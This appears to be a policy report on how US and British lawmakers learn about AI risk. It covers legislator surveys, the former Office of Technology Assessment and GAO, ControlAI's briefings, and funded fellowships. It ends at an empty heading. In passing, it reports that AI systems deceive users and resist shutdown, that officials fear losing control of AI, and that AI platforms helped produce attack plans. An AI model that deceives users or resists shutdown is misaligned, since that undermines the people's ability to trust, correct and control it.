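Researchers know little about lawmakers' views of AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports finding only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions of AI, a survey of 690 local officials.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, report one of the few surveys of state legislators. They invited everyone who had been sent the 2021 emails, and about 2 percent responded (129 legislators from 44 states). Of these, 73 percent chose the statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern over the statement that they would not be too difficult to address. Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (70 percent) hardly differed. Overall, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait.

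Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about remedies. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans. Republicans also ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as a source of advice on AI. Both parties ranked academics second out of seven groups on ethical and social questions. A lab's briefing may therefore be more welcome in a Republican office, while an academic's could be useful to either party.

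The 129 respondents were probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues, and they answered before ChatGPT existed. More recent evidence is more limited. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous six-question poll of 40 Ohio legislators from March 2026. Most said they used AI in their work, but they had not settled on how to regulate it or who should do so. DiMolfetta's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (2026) reports a September 2026 survey in which dozens of current and former officials saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of AI. It was not a survey of legislators, and nearly half of those surveyed had worked for the Defense Department.

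Members of Congress say more about catastrophic risk in public than they used to. In *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (2026), Amram counts 42 senators in the next Congress and 120 House members who have made statements that take it seriously. Anthropic's model Claude graded the statements, and Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. Because the count is based on public statements, it leaves out members who worry only in private and includes any who are just saying what voters want to hear.

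Alarm can also spread faster than a series of briefings. In September 2026, people inside Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Within days, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying that Congress should "act with urgency". But when members returned from recess, they still had little agreement on whether or how to intervene, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The warnings may have changed some members' views of the risk, or given members who were already worried a good moment to speak. It is hard to tell which, because nobody had asked them the same questions before the warnings.

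### How far the results apply to frontier labs

Frontier labs have some advantages over the lobbyists in these experiments. Anyone could easily have found out how many colleges applied for a state building grant, but few people can check a lab's account of an unreleased model or its assurance that testing went well. This makes the lab's information more valuable but also harder to trust. Camp and colleagues note that, in one standard theory, lobbyists' claims have little effect on legislators who consider the lobbyists' goals extreme, though claims that legislators can verify may have more.

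Lawmakers' opinions about AI may also be easier to change than their opinions about older issues. Jacobson and colleagues found that how politicians described a problem strongly affected early state laws. In Idaho, a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial met opposition when its supporters talked about racial bias. They dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, talked about transparency instead, and the bill passed unanimously. In Colorado, some of the most vocal opponents of a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing voted for a bill on facial recognition the following year, so they did not have a fixed position on AI as such. But Jacobson and colleagues think that positions have since hardened along party lines, which would make lawmakers harder for labs to persuade.

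The bills in the lobbying experiments were also obscure. Few voters follow grants for college buildings, so a legislator could support them at little political risk, yet the lobbying had no measurable effect. Frontier AI is in the news every day, so a briefing competes with party leaders, voters and reports of the latest incident. A lab might therefore have more influence on a detail that only specialists notice, such as the definition of a reportable incident, than on whether a member worries about AI at all. None of the experiments tested influence over such details.

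Most legislators in the experiments also got only one meeting or a few messages, while a lab with a permanent Washington office can keep talking to the same committee staff for years. Hall and Miler found the largest differences in effort among allies who had heard from lobbyists dozens of times.

Labs may have the most influence when their information reaches a lawmaker through someone else. The staffer in Zelizer's experiment got facts from bill sponsors, the state's fiscal office, federal agencies and academics, then presented them on behalf of a caucus that had taken no position. If an aide's main source on AI is a lab, the lawmaker may hear the lab's account from a person they trust without knowing its source. Even a lawmaker who discounts what lobbyists say would then have no reason to discount the lab's account.

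## Technology offices inside legislatures

A legislature can hire its own experts instead of relying on a lab's. A technology assessment office analyzes technology for legislators, either from within the legislature or as an outside body serving it. The US Congress created one in 1972 and closed it in 1995. In October 2026, five House members introduced a bill to bring it back.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

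Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) because too much of its technical advice came from people with a stake in its decisions. In the 1960s those people mostly worked for the executive branch or depended on its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) quotes a senator who complained in 1963 that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money" if Congress approved a program.

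An OTA study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also start a study, as could its director after consulting the board. Most members of Congress could not request one directly. The board, which had to approve the work, consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

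Staff then wrote the report with help from contractors and an outside panel. The panels brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), and the reports set out options without recommending one. A panel on AI safety testing might have included a lab's engineer, an academic critic and a hospital that buys AI software. The lab could have made its case, but other panelists would have answered it before the report reached Congress.

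The committee that asked for a study got the full report, and every member could see a summary. OTA's staff also testified, briefed committees and wrote shorter memos. They produced about 750 reports and other publications. By the end, OTA cost about $22 million a year and had around 200 staff, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The staff count probably includes contractors, since Congress capped the office's own employees at 143.

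OTA took years to earn both parties' trust. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the office. Some board members had their own aides working there. The board then stopped getting involved in hiring and choosing panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, tried to keep the office out of partisan fights.

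### Why Congress closed it

Republicans took control of Congress in 1995 after promising a smaller government, and OTA was an easy first target. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, admitted the office had done a good job but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, did "very much the same thing". *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that Senate Republicans also thought the research service could take over many of OTA's duties. The Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed and warned that a merger would harm the research service. A House proposal to move most of OTA's money and staff to the research service did not become law.

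Critics also thought OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they often arrived "well after the decisions had been made". Supporters replied that the office gave committees briefings and memos while they waited.

The most serious accusation was political bias, and the main example was missile defense. In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. OTA refused, and three outside reviewers backed the paper. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in its own paper that the reviewers had been unsympathetic to missile defense and that some OTA staff wanted to discredit the plan, but it also praised OTA's quality control. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in Congress as a Democrat, said in 2016 that the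 technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had therefore said so.

An office that assesses whether technology works must sometimes tell powerful people that their favorite program doesn't work, so an accusation of bias is weak evidence that the office is biased. But OTA's rules made it hard to reassure Republicans. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, so every House committee chair who requested a study before then was a Democrat.

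The Federation of American Scientists says OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. This is plausible, since members who could not request studies had little to lose from the closure. The federation supports reviving OTA, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how unpopular it was.

### What Congress has now

GAO took over part of OTA's work. It published its first technology assessment, on biometrics at the border, in 2002, but had completed only 16 by April 2020. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team with 49 staff. The team has since grown to more than 100, and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 staff for that year.

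Some of the team's work resembles the help that lobbyists give their allies in Hall and Deardorff's model. In 2023 and 2024, the team and other GAO experts commented on 17 draft bills, many of them about AI. They advised one committee's staff on a set of AI bills for six months, sometimes answering within 24 hours. They have also written questions for hearing witnesses, which gives an aide who needs questions the day before a hearing an alternative to calling a lobbyist.

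| GAO product | Usual turnaround | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical consultation | As little as 24 hours | Comments on a draft bill for a committee chair, 2024 |
| Two-page "Spotlight" | About three months | AI agents, 2025 |
| Technology assessment | Longer, though GAO has sped some up | AI and cybersecurity, 2026 |
| Audit of federal agencies | Under nine months for a fast one | Government purchases of AI, 2026 |

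GAO gave at least 67 consultations on AI in those two years, or about one every 11 days for a Congress with 535 voting members. It said in early 2025 that it had responded to every request it received on science and technology. Congress may therefore be asking for less help than GAO could provide, perhaps because many aides don't know the help is available. In 2024 GAO began assigning senior officials as "ambassadors" to members who do not lead committees, and these officials contacted more than 150 members that year.

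In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) urged agencies to collect and apply the lessons of their AI purchases. GAO published a framework in May for comparing the United States' AI competitiveness with other countries', and recommended in a separate report that the White House budget office do more about AI's privacy risks. In November, GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) described how attackers and defenders use the technology. Much of GAO's 2026 work on AI concerns how the government buys and uses it, which suits an auditing agency but is less useful to a committee trying to judge the quality of a frontier lab's safety tests.

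In 2019, the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit, completed a review requested by Congress and found several gaps in the science advice Congress receives. By its own assessment, GAO has since "substantially closed" them. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that GAO's science team was "better than nothing" but did not fully replace OTA.

GAO's budget is also at risk for reasons unrelated to technology. The agency has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws, and the White House disputes its authority to do so. In May 2026 a House committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's funding by 25 percent (Heller, 2026, *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*). In November the Senate's Republican appropriators instead proposed an increase of nearly 6 percent, to $860 million. GAO had no permanent head at the time. If the House cut became law, the science team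 might well lose some of the staff it has hired since 2019.

Any member of Congress can use the Congressional Research Service. It had 543 employees in fiscal 2019, but they cover every subject Congress deals with. The service can explain what a bill would change or summarize published research on a risk, but it is less suited to finding out what a new model can do. The 2019 review recommended that it give more quick answers on science and technology.

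### Britain and Germany

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. It is best known for briefings of a few pages, which outside experts review before publication. Like OTA's reports, the briefings don't recommend policies. They are much closer in length to GAO's Spotlights, so a busy legislator might read one in full.

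Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology assessment office since 1990, run under contract by a research institute. The office released a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's launch, which Transformer attributes to Germany never having closed its equivalent of OTA. Some of OTA's reports took three times as long, so an established office need not be slow. But the German office was studying a publicly available product, and a study of an unreleased model would have needed the developer's help.

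Britain and Germany are not close guides to what would work in Congress, because their legislators leave more policy development to civil servants and have less need for an office that can help them write laws.

### Skill without access

A technology office could do a lot to ease Congress's shortage of technical skill. Its staff could check a bill's computing threshold or a lab's summary of its tests, and apply what they learned to later bills. Most of this work would not require people at the cutting edge of AI, whom Kosar doubts such an office could attract. Someone who understands how safety tests go wrong can ask a lab good questions without being able to build a frontier model.

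Access is harder to provide. GAO can investigate anything that it can buy. For a 2023 audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements and sent them to a laboratory, which found that 11 did not fully match their labels. Similarly, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests in which investigators secretly used common AI platforms to create viable attack plans. Neither method works on a model that a lab has not released.

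GAO often has to rely on what companies choose to publish about events outside public view. The examples of AI-assisted attacks in GAO's November cybersecurity assessment come from industry reporting. In one, a criminal used several AI agents to test whether malicious software could evade detection. Security companies have good reason to publish such cases because doing so advertises their ability to catch attacks, but a lab has less reason to publish a case that embarrasses it. GAO's review process can catch mistakes in published accounts, but it can't identify cases that companies never disclosed.

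OTA's board could subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress never repealed the law granting this power. The board had 12 voting members, split evenly between the parties, so a subpoena would need support from both parties if every member voted. A revived board could in principle demand the logs of a lab's internal safety tests.

But a subpoena only produces records that already exist, and the board would have to know roughly what to ask for. The same law bars OTA from running laboratories or test facilities, so its staff could not test the model themselves to fill gaps in the logs. They could hire an outside organization, but the lab would still have to give that organization access. Government testing institutes, which some labs allow to examine models before release, may be a more practical source of this evidence.

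### Whether such offices change what legislators do

There is little evidence on whether the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) influenced legislation. Some members of Congress credited it with shaping laws on energy, health care and national security, while others complained in the 1970s that most of its studies went unused. Neither claim is based on a comparison with what Congress would have done without the office.

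OTA's closure doesn't provide that comparison, because House committees lost more than a third of their staff at about the same time and the majority party changed. If Congress wrote worse technology laws after 1995, any of these changes could be the reason. After OTA closed, Congress commissioned more work from the National Academies, a group of scientific institutions that advise the government, but the amount soon fell back to its earlier level. Members either didn't miss OTA's reports much or didn't find the National Academies' reports a good substitute.

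GAO has better data on whether federal agencies take its advice. Between 2019 and early 2025, its science team's audits produced 210 recommendations, and agencies carried out 94 of them. The count of 17 draft bills shows how much GAO did for legislators, but not whether they took its advice. Researchers could learn more by comparing the drafts before and after GAO's comments.

The closest experimental evidence is Zelizer's study, in which legislators cosponsored more of the bills that a caucus staffer explained to them. These one-on-one briefings resemble GAO's consultations much more than OTA's long reports, though the staffer worked for a caucus with an interest in veterans, not for a neutral agency.

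Hall and Deardorff's model suggests how an office could affect the priority of different risks. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 2, a lobbyist matched a member's work on biological weapons but not on biased hiring software, which the member considered equally important. Suppose a technology office now adds an hour of work for every hour the member's staff spend on either risk.

| Who matches the staff's hours | Biological weapons | Hiring software | Ratio |
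|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist on weapons | 66.7 hours | 16.7 hours | 4 |
| Lobbyist on weapons, technology office on both | 112.5 hours | 50 hours | 2.25 |
| Lobbyist on weapons, technology office on hiring software | 57.1 hours | 57.1 hours | 1 |

Neutral help triples the work on hiring software and narrows the gap, but biological weapons still get more than twice as many hours. To close the gap, the technology office would have to concentrate on the risk that has no lobbyist. That would be difficult for an agency that mostly answers requests, because members' requests already reflect the help they get from lobbyists. GAO often chooses the subjects of its technology assessments, which gives it some room to study neglected risks. But audits that Congress requests or requires take priority over work GAO starts itself. A neutral agency that openly favored neglected causes might also soon face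 accusations of bias, as OTA did.

The two kinds of help may not be equally useful, though the model assumes they are. A lobbyist can tell a member which colleagues will object to a bill and help win them over, while GAO can check the bill's definitions but has to stay out of the politics.

### Attempts to revive the office

Because the 1972 law is still in force, Congress could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a new board and advisory council. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law did not include it.

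The bill introduced on October 29, 2026 would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Its lead sponsor is Mark Takano, a California Democrat, and its supporters include Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, who have both helped write bills on frontier AI. Another sponsor, Sean Casten of Illinois, said he was confident judging energy technology but could not claim the same expertise in cybersecurity, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

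The sponsors have tried to answer some of the old complaints. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplicating their work (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*). Two weeks is enough time to explain how a safety test works, but probably not to determine whether a lab ran it properly.

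A technology office in Congress might include scientists and engineers on leave for up to a year from universities, research groups or industry. An engineer on leave from a frontier lab would know things that few other applicants did, but would also have reason to stay on good terms with the lab. If most of the staff left after a year, the office's turnover would be even worse than in the rest of Congress.

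The bill does not set a budget, and the most recent request was $6 million a year. OTA's final budget would be worth about $45 million today, and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. Compared with either figure, $6 million would pay for a very small office. The Senate draft would give GAO more than eight times Graves's estimate.

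According to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*, some conservatives still doubt that OTA's approach works, and its political history counts against it. As a cheaper alternative, the 2019 review recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a small advisory office to help the main science and technology committees recruit their own experts. This might do more to build demand, because an expert on a committee's staff is likely to know when to call GAO and how to use the answer.

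AI may have made members of Congress more eager for help. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said Congress needed to "dramatically increase the base knowledge" of its members to legislate meaningfully (Politico, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA*, 2026). The federation says its own AI team, which gives lawmakers free technical help and policy proposals, is too small to meet the need.

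Earlier revival bills all failed, and the sponsors of this one introduced it with only about two months left to pass it. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it. Kosar said that Congress could fund its support agencies at whatever level it liked, and that their cost was a tiny share of the federal budget. But voters often assume that Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to ask for more.

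## Civil society briefings and privately funded fellows

Nonprofits provide some of the technical help that Congress won't pay for. Some give lawmakers briefings on AI, and others pay the salaries of engineers and scientists who work in congressional offices for months at a time. These are information subsidies too, since someone outside the legislature pays for them and hopes to affect what lawmakers do. The money often comes from philanthropists with strong views about AI or government.

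Hall and Deardorff expect such groups to get meetings without giving campaign money, because offices need the help, but they expect most of those meetings to be with members who share the groups' aims. A nonprofit with three advocates doesn't have the staff time to write speeches for a member who will never give them.

### ControlAI's campaign

The best documented example is ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants an international ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It began briefing British lawmakers in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. García Martínez (2025), who leads the work there, describes her method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first approached parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she also wrote to others and kept following up with those who didn't answer.

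Lawmakers who accepted got a briefing of about 45 minutes. García Martínez relies heavily on a 2023 statement in which AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. She shows lawmakers the list of signatories, because they have little reason to take her word for it. Some object that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. She answers that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some company employees were willing to lose millions of dollars in equity to speak about them too.

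Besides explaining what the technology might do, she brings lawmakers press articles and evidence of what voters think. In a poll that ControlAI ran with YouGov, 87 percent of respondents wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

García Martínez then asks the lawmaker to support a short public statement and to suggest a colleague she could meet. The statement repeats the 2023 warning, says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Staffers and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction".

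By February 2026, more than 100 lawmakers had signed. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes García Martínez's 140 introductory briefings, 126 with parliamentarians themselves and 14 with staff alone. MPs accounted for 42 percent, members of the House of Lords for 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22 percent. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, much as the theory of allies as messengers would predict. In May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed, and the rate later rose to about one in two.

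ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), says that its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. In the United States, it had mostly reached aides and had met only 18 members of Congress in person. The Canadian campaign consists of one former AI safety researcher, who writes as Ishual. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026), he says that he has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025 and that more than 40 now support ControlAI's Canadian statement.

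### What lawmakers knew beforehand

García Martínez estimated in 2025 that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using a chatbot for tasks such as drafting a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One parliamentarian assumed that if a company were building something dangerous, its board would stop it. Many were surprised to learn that AI systems deceive users or resist shutdown without engineers programming them to do so.

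Most of the lawmakers ControlAI meets have never heard of the 2023 statement, according to Miotti, Amadori and Alfour in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Several MPs and staffers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

Congressional offices had similar gaps in knowledge. García Martínez quotes a US advocate who visited at least five offices in December 2024, including some on the Judiciary Committee, and found people there very surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A district office director asked the same advocate for material explaining what a data center is.

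These accounts are impressions from people whose case for funding depends on lawmakers needing briefings, and nobody tested the lawmakers' knowledge. Lawmakers who already understood AI well may also have turned down an introductory meeting. Still, the accounts are plausible given how few staff British lawmakers have. García Martínez says MPs typically employ three to five people, many of whom mainly handle constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have no staff. Lawmakers probably know more now, after a year in which AI was constantly in the news.

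### What the signatures show

An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, compared ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns to judge how well it worked. The writers, lgonza and a co-author, belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI staff helped found the group and could comment on a draft, so the assessment is not independent, and the writers acknowledge a potential conflict of interest.

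By May 5, 2026, about three full-time advisers had recruited 125 supporters for ControlAI in the United Kingdom's legislatures. The table compares ControlAI's campaign with three of the others. The last column divides the yearly rate by the assessment's estimates of how many full-time staff worked on Parliament.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Per year | Per year for each full-time adviser |
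|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125 | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum), from 2011 | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill), from 2020 | 246 | 45 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (climate law), from 2005 | 412 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited supporters quickly for a small team working on an unfamiliar issue. According to the assessment, ControlAI also got more signatures per adviser than Zero Hour, but that depends on whether Zero Hour had one adviser or two. The campaigns asked for different things. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which takes little commitment, yet that campaign led to the Climate Change Act 2008.

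It is harder to say how many lawmakers signed because of a briefing. The assessment has no control group of similar lawmakers whom ControlAI did not contact. Lawmakers also chose whether to attend, and those willing to spend 45 minutes discussing human extinction were probably more open to the message than their colleagues. The 125 supporters make up about 9 percent of UK parliamentarians, so the high success rate in meetings is weak evidence of how the rest would respond. García Martínez herself thinks deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also helped.

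ControlAI could find out more with little extra effort. Its advisers can't invite every lawmaker at once, so they could send invitations in random order and compare the lawmakers they invited first with those not yet invited.

Even when a briefing leads a lawmaker to sign the statement, the signature is weak evidence that the lawmaker's view of AI risk changed. The statement's first sentence only reports what experts have said, and a lawmaker could support binding rules because of fraud or deepfakes. The signature is even weaker evidence that the lawmaker's priorities changed. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what a parliamentarian could do, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." When ControlAI had about 120 supporters, Miotti and colleagues counted 21 public declarations in which British lawmakers it had briefed mentioned AI extinction risk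 or preventing superintelligence. In Canada, *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, an account of another AI safety nonprofit, reports that more and more parliamentarians and officials have expressed sincere concern after briefings, but that superintelligence "has yet to become a political priority in Ottawa".

A few British supporters have gone well beyond signing and have backed legislation. In March 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let the government shut down data centers or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister to back it. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government refused.

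Another MP, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, wants the government to restrict development of superintelligent AI and pursue an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported in mid-November that such a debate was still to come.

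ControlAI's help with Sobel's amendment is close to what Hall and Deardorff describe, since an ally did the parliamentary work and a specialist made it easier. ControlAI also offers MPs a complete draft bill to introduce. Its early briefings fit their model less well. Few lawmakers had any position on superintelligence in 2024, so ControlAI had no list of allies to help. It had to find sympathetic lawmakers or win them over, and its records don't show which it did.

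### Groups that brief on other risks

ControlAI briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, but not on discrimination, job loss or any other AI risk. Miotti and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they think a vague dislike of AI leads to weak policies that would not prevent superintelligence. A lawmaker who heard only from ControlAI and a lab could therefore learn a lot about extinction and curing diseases, but nothing about software that unfairly rejects job applicants.

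Labor unions brief lawmakers on automation and on employers' use of AI to monitor staff. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, can bring in a warehouse worker or nurse to explain what a system does in practice, which a lab's engineers may not know. Unions also have campaign money and members in many districts, so it is hard to tell from their example whether information alone gets a group access to lawmakers.

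Civil rights groups work on discrimination and surveillance. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of national organizations, has a center devoted to technology. These groups can tell an aide how existing law on housing or hiring applies to an algorithm, and they have often worked with the same offices on those laws for decades.

Child-safety advocates have an advantage because lawmakers immediately understand the problem they work on. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, tests chatbots that teenagers use. One of its staff testified at a Senate hearing in September 2025, as did parents whose teenage sons had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. Outsiders could study this risk without a lab's permission because the products were already on sale and the families had the transcripts.

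ControlAI is unusual in publishing a running count of its meetings, so its campaign is easier to describe than the other groups' work, but not necessarily larger or more effective. The chatbot bills in Congress suggest that the child-safety groups have found many willing lawmakers.

### Fellows inside congressional offices

TechCongress, a nonprofit, has placed nearly 140 technologists in Congress as fellows since 2015. The fellows write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings. TechCongress sends equal numbers to Democratic and Republican offices. According to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*, early-career fellows earn $6,125 a month from January to October 2026, and mid-career fellows earn $96,720 a year.

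TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes the work of the 15 fellows who started in 2026. Five deal with privacy, three with work or the workforce, and one, on the Democratic staff of the House Judiciary Committee, with surveillance. Others handle chip export controls or data center energy use. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk, though a few include AI regulation or governance more generally.

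The Horizon Fellowship covers a wider range of institutions. It places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks for up to two years, and has more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists pay of $113,000 a year for fellows and $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 toward health care. A full fellow therefore earns about 45 percent more than the median House legislative assistant, and the office does not have to pay the salary.

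The Foundation for American Innovation's program instead trains mid-career conservatives who already work in Congress or the administration, so it gives offices knowledge but no extra staff. That knowledge may last longer, because a TechCongress fellow who leaves in October takes most of what they learned with them.

For an average House member, who has three or four legislative staff, one fellow is a large addition, but the funder's subject may get only part of the benefit. In the earlier example, an office had 100 hours and spent 20 of them on AI. Suppose it now gets a fellow who works 40 hours, all on AI. With 140 hours, the member would ideally put 28 into AI. The fellow already exceeds that, so the office moves all 20 of its own AI hours to other issues. AI work rises from 20 hours to 40 and other work rises from 80 to 100, so other issues get half of the added time.

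This calculation doesn't account for skill. An engineer who notices that a bill's definition would cover every smartphone may contribute more than a count of hours would indicate. Fellows don't give an office more access to a lab's internal test results, though, because the lab is no more obliged to show them to a fellow than to any other aide.

### Disputes over who pays

Transformer reports criticism that technology fellowships too often have links to the tech industry. Company funding could influence fellows' work, and so could their career plans. A fellow who hopes to join a lab next year may be reluctant to draft a bill that the lab would oppose, even if no company helped pay the fellow's salary.

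Kevin Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade skilled people to stay in government. He still asks why Congress relies on the private sector to "supply brain power" when it could hire people itself. TechCongress also wants Congress to do its own hiring in the long term. The Hewlett Foundation, one of its funders, says the program will have succeeded when Congress no longer needs it. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two more grants to the program, of $450,000 each, in 2023 and 2026.

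Critics of Horizon have focused on one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The funder was central to setting up Horizon in 2022 and paid for fellows in Senate offices. Critics feared that its network was drawing Washington's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner.

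A funder could have this effect without giving fellows instructions, by choosing people who already care about catastrophic risk. Colleagues may also trust a fellow more than a visiting lobbyist, as they seemed to trust the caucus staffer in Zelizer's experiment. However, fellows work for a member who can assign them to something else, and Congress has continued to introduce bills on chatbots and other present harms. TechCongress's varied placements are reassuring about that program but don't settle the complaint about Horizon, which selects its own fellows.

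Some donors remain anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI companies to be more open, for passing at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. ControlAI's US branch is also a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, according to its *About Us* page. Such groups generally do not have to name their donors publicly.

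Philanthropic money is also not always separate from the labs. Anthropic has given $20 million to Public First Action. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million to AI safety causes in 2026. A nonprofit that accepts a grant from the foundation can still give lawmakers honest advice, but lawmakers should know about the grant when the advice concerns OpenAI.

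### Resources compared with the labs'

Fellowships are cheap compared with corporate lobbying. TechCongress's stipends come to about $1.2 million if its seven senior fellows each stay for a year and the other eight for ten months. Anthropic spent more than that on federal lobbying in the first three months of 2026. The stipend total excludes recruitment, training and health benefits. Horizon spends more, with expenses of $5.2 million in the highest year that Grantable lists.

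The labs and their allies also have much better access to governments. In British transparency records for late 2024 through 2025, lgonza and the co-author count at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI was mostly trying to meet ordinary MPs and peers, whose meetings with companies do not appear in these records, so the gap in Parliament could be larger or smaller.

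Taken together, groups concerned with catastrophic risk have substantial philanthropic funding. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving alone gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, much more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying. But AI safety funding also pays for research and training, and the organizations that talk to lawmakers can be small. The AI Policy Institute, whose polls ControlAI sometimes shows to lawmakers, has a base budget of $3.87 million for its charitable work in 2026.

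ControlAI wants $50 million a year. Miotti and colleagues say this would pay for about 18 advocates in Congress, enough to meet every member within three to six months, as well as campaigns in the other G7 countries and extensive advertising. They put the chance of an international ban at about 10 percent with that budget and 30 percent with $500 million. A reader of the LessWrong version, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, pointed out that, according to a footnote, these odds are mostly "gut feeling". The staffing plan is more credible than the odds because ControlAI has already shown how many offices one person can visit.

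Small groups can also disappear quickly. The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strong safety laws, lost its traditional donors. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to close within 30 days without new money. He said closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing.

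## Independent evaluators as a source for lawmakers

Independent evaluators can sometimes examine a lab's unreleased models, which congressional fellows and visiting advocates cannot do. The best known is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews labs' safety claims. The British and US governments also run testing bodies. As of early December 2026, none of these evaluators had a legal right to enter a lab, so what they could tell lawmakers depended on what the lab agreed to.

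### What access adds

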